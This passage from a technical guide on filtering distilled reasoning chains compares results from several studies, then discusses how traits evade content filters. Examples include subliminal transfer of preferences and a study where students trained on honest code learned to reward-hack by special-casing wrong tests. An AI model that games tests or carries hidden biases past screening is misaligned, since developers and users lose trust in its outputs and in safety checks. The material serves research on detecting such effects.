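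| Chains used for training | All eight tests | Mathematics tests | Code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9% | 65.6% | 15.2% |
| Random half | 41.6% | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Shortest answers | 41.1% | 63.7% | 14.8% |
| Non-English answers removed | 41.1% | 63.1% | 14.2% |
| Answers verified by a GPT model | 40.0% | 61.4% | 13.1% |
| Long paragraphs removed | 38.0% | 64.5% | 5.7% |

The standard errors in the first column are 0.4 or 0.5 points, so most of the filters are hard to distinguish from random selection. Verification was probably worse than random selection, because its deficit of 1.6 points is about two and a half times the standard error of the difference.

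In the last row, removing chains with long paragraphs hardly changed the mathematics score but cut the code score by more than half. The test should include an unrelated task because a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed that drop.

In Guha and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the best filter for code chains was a small text classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. For science, the best filter kept the longest answers. But training on all the answers gave similar results in all three subjects, so they left answer filtering out of their final recipe. For an earlier release of 114,000 examples, they had removed chains with wrong answers.

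The experiment is least informative about mild filters. If a filter rejects 5% of the chains, a sample from the remaining 95% is nearly the same as a random sample of all of them, so even a very good filter would show little effect. The questions had also already passed a filter for difficulty or response length, and the teacher was strong. A weaker teacher might produce more chains that an answer filter would remove.

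### Three filters in DC-CoT

DC-CoT, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares three ways of selecting chains. The first keeps chains in which the teacher's answer is right. The second keeps chains for questions that the student gets wrong, to select for difficulty. The third uses an LLM judge to score each chain for qualities such as coherence, correctness and clarity. The table shows the average over seven text benchmarks, along with results on WebArena, where the model carries out tasks on websites, and CLEVR, which has questions about pictures of simple objects.

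| Chains used for training | Text average | WebArena | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers only) | 42.8% | 30.1% | 52.1% |
| All | 41.8% | 22.8% | 54.0% |
| Teacher's answer right | 44.7% | 14.7% | 67.6% |
| Student's answer wrong | 43.9% | 27.6% | 57.0% |
| Approved by the judge | 41.0% | 15.6% | 54.1% |

The paper describes the judge filter as highly effective and says that it often surpasses simpler methods. But in the paper's results, the judge filter has the lowest text average of the three filters and beats both others on only three of eleven tests. For text, the row labelled "No Selection" repeats the scores of the student trained without any chains. The proper baseline is the student trained on all the chains, which scored 41.8%. Compared with that baseline, filtering for right answers scored 2.9 points higher and the judge filter scored 0.8 points lower.

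The judge's quality may be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues report strong agreement between GPT-4o and human experts (a kappa of 0.84), but they list Llama-2-70B, a much older model, as the judge for text.

Even the gain from keeping only chains with correct answers is hard to attribute to correctness. On the four benchmarks in the data-quantity experiment, this filter raised the average score by about 4 points, whereas halving the data raised it by 16. The main comparison has no random subsets of matching size, which could separate the effect of correctness from that of using less data. The same filter lowered the WebArena score by 8 points and raised the CLEVR score by almost 14, so an average over both would have hidden most of its effect. Only the text scores are means of three runs.

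### Difficulty and diversity in NaturalThoughts

Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions from a broad collection that includes science, economics, law and medicine. They compared random selection with rules based on difficulty and diversity. They treated a question as difficult if DeepSeek-R1 and a model that does not write long chains gave different answers, and kept those questions. For diversity, they had a model label the strategies in each chain, such as checking a result or backtracking, and favoured chains with five to eight strategies. The table averages Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's published scores on GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

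| Selection rule | 10,000 chains | 100,000 chains | 500,000 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4% | 50.3% | 53.5% |
| Two models disagree | 47.6% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Long responses favoured | 47.5% | 51.4% | 54.4% |
| Varied reasoning strategies | 47.3% | 51.2% | 54.8% |

All three rules beat random selection by about one point at the smallest size, but using ten times as many randomly selected chains improved the score by almost four points. Disagreement was the best rule at 10,000 and 100,000 chains and the worst at 500,000. A filter chosen by testing on a small set may therefore be the wrong one for a large set.

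The choice of student model mattered too. With 10,000 chains, the three rules improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. With 500,000 chains, selecting for varied strategies scored almost the same as random selection.

Selecting equal numbers of questions from each subject lowered the Llama student's average to 42.4%, four points below random selection. Varied strategies seem more useful than varied subjects, although the strategy rule also excluded chains with very few or very many strategies. The chains selected by that rule were about as long as randomly selected ones, so length cannot explain the rule's gain.

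### Circular tests

Some researchers test a filter by grading the chains it selected. In *Self-Enhanced Reasoning Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small GPT-2 models write their own reasoning for common-sense questions. The researchers removed outputs that contained no reasoning, were too short or repeated themselves. They then removed any remaining outputs with a perplexity below 5, the reverse of a perplexity ceiling, because they expected real reasoning from such weak models to be rare and therefore improbable.

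After each filter, Llama-3-8B-Instruct graded 100 of the remaining outputs for coherence, relevance, logical consistency and completeness. Grades improved most when the researchers added the perplexity filter. This shows only that the remaining text looked better to the grading model. Chains that readers rate highly can still produce weak students, and the researchers did not compare students trained with and without the perplexity filter.

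With the full method, GPT-2 Large scored 26.0% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 22.9% after ordinary training on a teacher's chains and 20% from guessing. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the perplexity filter.

A test is also circular if the same judge selects the chains and grades the student's reasoning, as happened with CaSE. Using a different judge for grading helps, but it is better to check an outcome, such as whether the student gives the right repayment date.

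Trying many filters on one benchmark causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 useless filters, and each student's score has an independent standard error of 0.5 points. On average, the best of the 20 will appear about 0.9 points better than it is. Guha and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside four benchmarks until they had finished all their pipeline experiments.

### Effects that an average can hide

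In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) tested two filters that improved different things. Their teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, attempted 2,500 competition problems, more than half of which asked for proofs. When an attempt failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it with a reference solution, cut the chain back to its last useful paragraph, and inserted a hint in the teacher's own style. The teacher then continued from the hint. This produced 2,130 completed chains.

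The researchers recorded how each chain was produced and used these records to find faulty ones. The first filter removed 121 damaged chains. In most of these, an attempt to shorten the reasoning had left defects, or the reasoning had spilled into the final solution. The second filter removed another 219 chains in which the teacher made no progress even with the strongest hints. They predicted that the first filter would improve the student's best work and that the second would mainly help it finish.

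Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained separately on each version of the data. Each trained model then attempted 45 olympiad proofs 32 times each, and every attempt was marked out of 7.

| Training chains | Mean proof score | Attempts scoring 6 or more | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,130 | 1.21 | 25 of 1,440 | 61.5% |
| Damaged chains removed | 1.15 | 41 of 1,440 | 64.4% |
| Over-hinted chains removed too | 1.14 | 45 of 1,440 | 64.2% |

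The first filter slightly lowered the mean proof score but greatly increased the number of nearly complete proofs. A developer who looked only at the mean would have rejected it. The second filter had little effect on either measure, but the number of attempts that ended on their own rose from 820 to 927. Among the rest, the share that had fallen into repetition dropped from 80% to 70%, or from roughly 500 attempts to 360.

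The researchers defined the filters from the production record, not from test results, so the match with their predictions is good evidence. But the test was small, with high-scoring attempts on only five to eight of the 45 problems, and it had no control with 121 random chains removed.

In their AIME results, the student trained on all 2,130 chains scored 1.0 point higher than a student trained on the teacher's unhinted chains, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 4.3. The student trained on the chains that passed the first filter scored 3.9 points higher than the same baseline, with an interval from 1.0 to 6.9. Only the second gain is clearly above zero, but it is a common mistake to conclude from this that the filter caused the difference between the two gains. Establishing that would require an interval for the direct comparison of the two students.

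### Traits that pass content filters

Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Two lines of research show how a student model can pick up a trait that a content filter was meant to keep out.

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows their design. A system prompt instructs a teacher model to love a certain animal, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. A filter rejects any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student, which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of these lists and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

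Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on numbers with no visible reference to wolves, yet the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. The effect was fragile. The same trained model mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the system prompt was left empty in the final test. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

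Later studies confirm the effect but disagree about how far it extends. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that its strength depended on the trait, task and model, and one model, Ministral, did not show it at all. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in eight new training tasks, including one built from mathematical reasoning chains. In a summarisation task, the student almost always picked up a preference for whales but never one for giraffes.

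Paraphrasing the text does not reliably stop a student model from picking up the teacher's preferences. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases of ordinary text raised students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, even though the paraphrases had passed strict content checks. The rises were similar (18.1 and 12.8 points) when the text explicitly contradicted the teacher's preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that paraphrasing often failed to stop the transfer.

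Most of this evidence comes from teachers and students that started as the same model, so it matters most to developers who train a model on chains from an earlier version of itself. They can test the teacher for unwanted traits before using its chains, and ask the student questions unrelated to the training task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning* shows that testing the student requires a control student trained on a neutral teacher's output, because even neutral training can shift a model's preferences.

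A trait can also pass through the visible reasoning. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) used coding problems that each had one wrong test. A model can "hack" such a problem by writing code that treats the wrong test as a special case. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that encouraged hacking, sampled ten solutions per problem, and selected ones that did not hack. They screened these with an LLM judge, then removed two or three more hacks by hand. They then trained on the remaining 146 honest solutions without the system prompt.

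Training on these solutions made the student hack more, probably because many of the reasoning chains taught it to think about the tests first, even though the final code was honest. Half of the chains mentioned a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong.

The effect also depended on the student. The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often before training. For every student, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it. Because the effect appeared in different models, the researchers concluded that it was not purely subliminal. Training only on the final code, or on rewritten reasoning, would help show how much the chains contributed, but they had not tried either when they discussed the results with readers.

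The same thing could happen with deposits. Suppose a developer tells the teacher to side with landlords whenever it can, then keeps only the chains with the right repayment date. Many of those chains might start with a search for a reason to excuse the landlord and abandon it when none turns up. They would pass both the answer check and the check on the keys. The developer would have to test the student on disputes where the agreement is ambiguous, and compare it with a student trained on chains from a neutral prompt, to find out whether it had learned to favour landlords.
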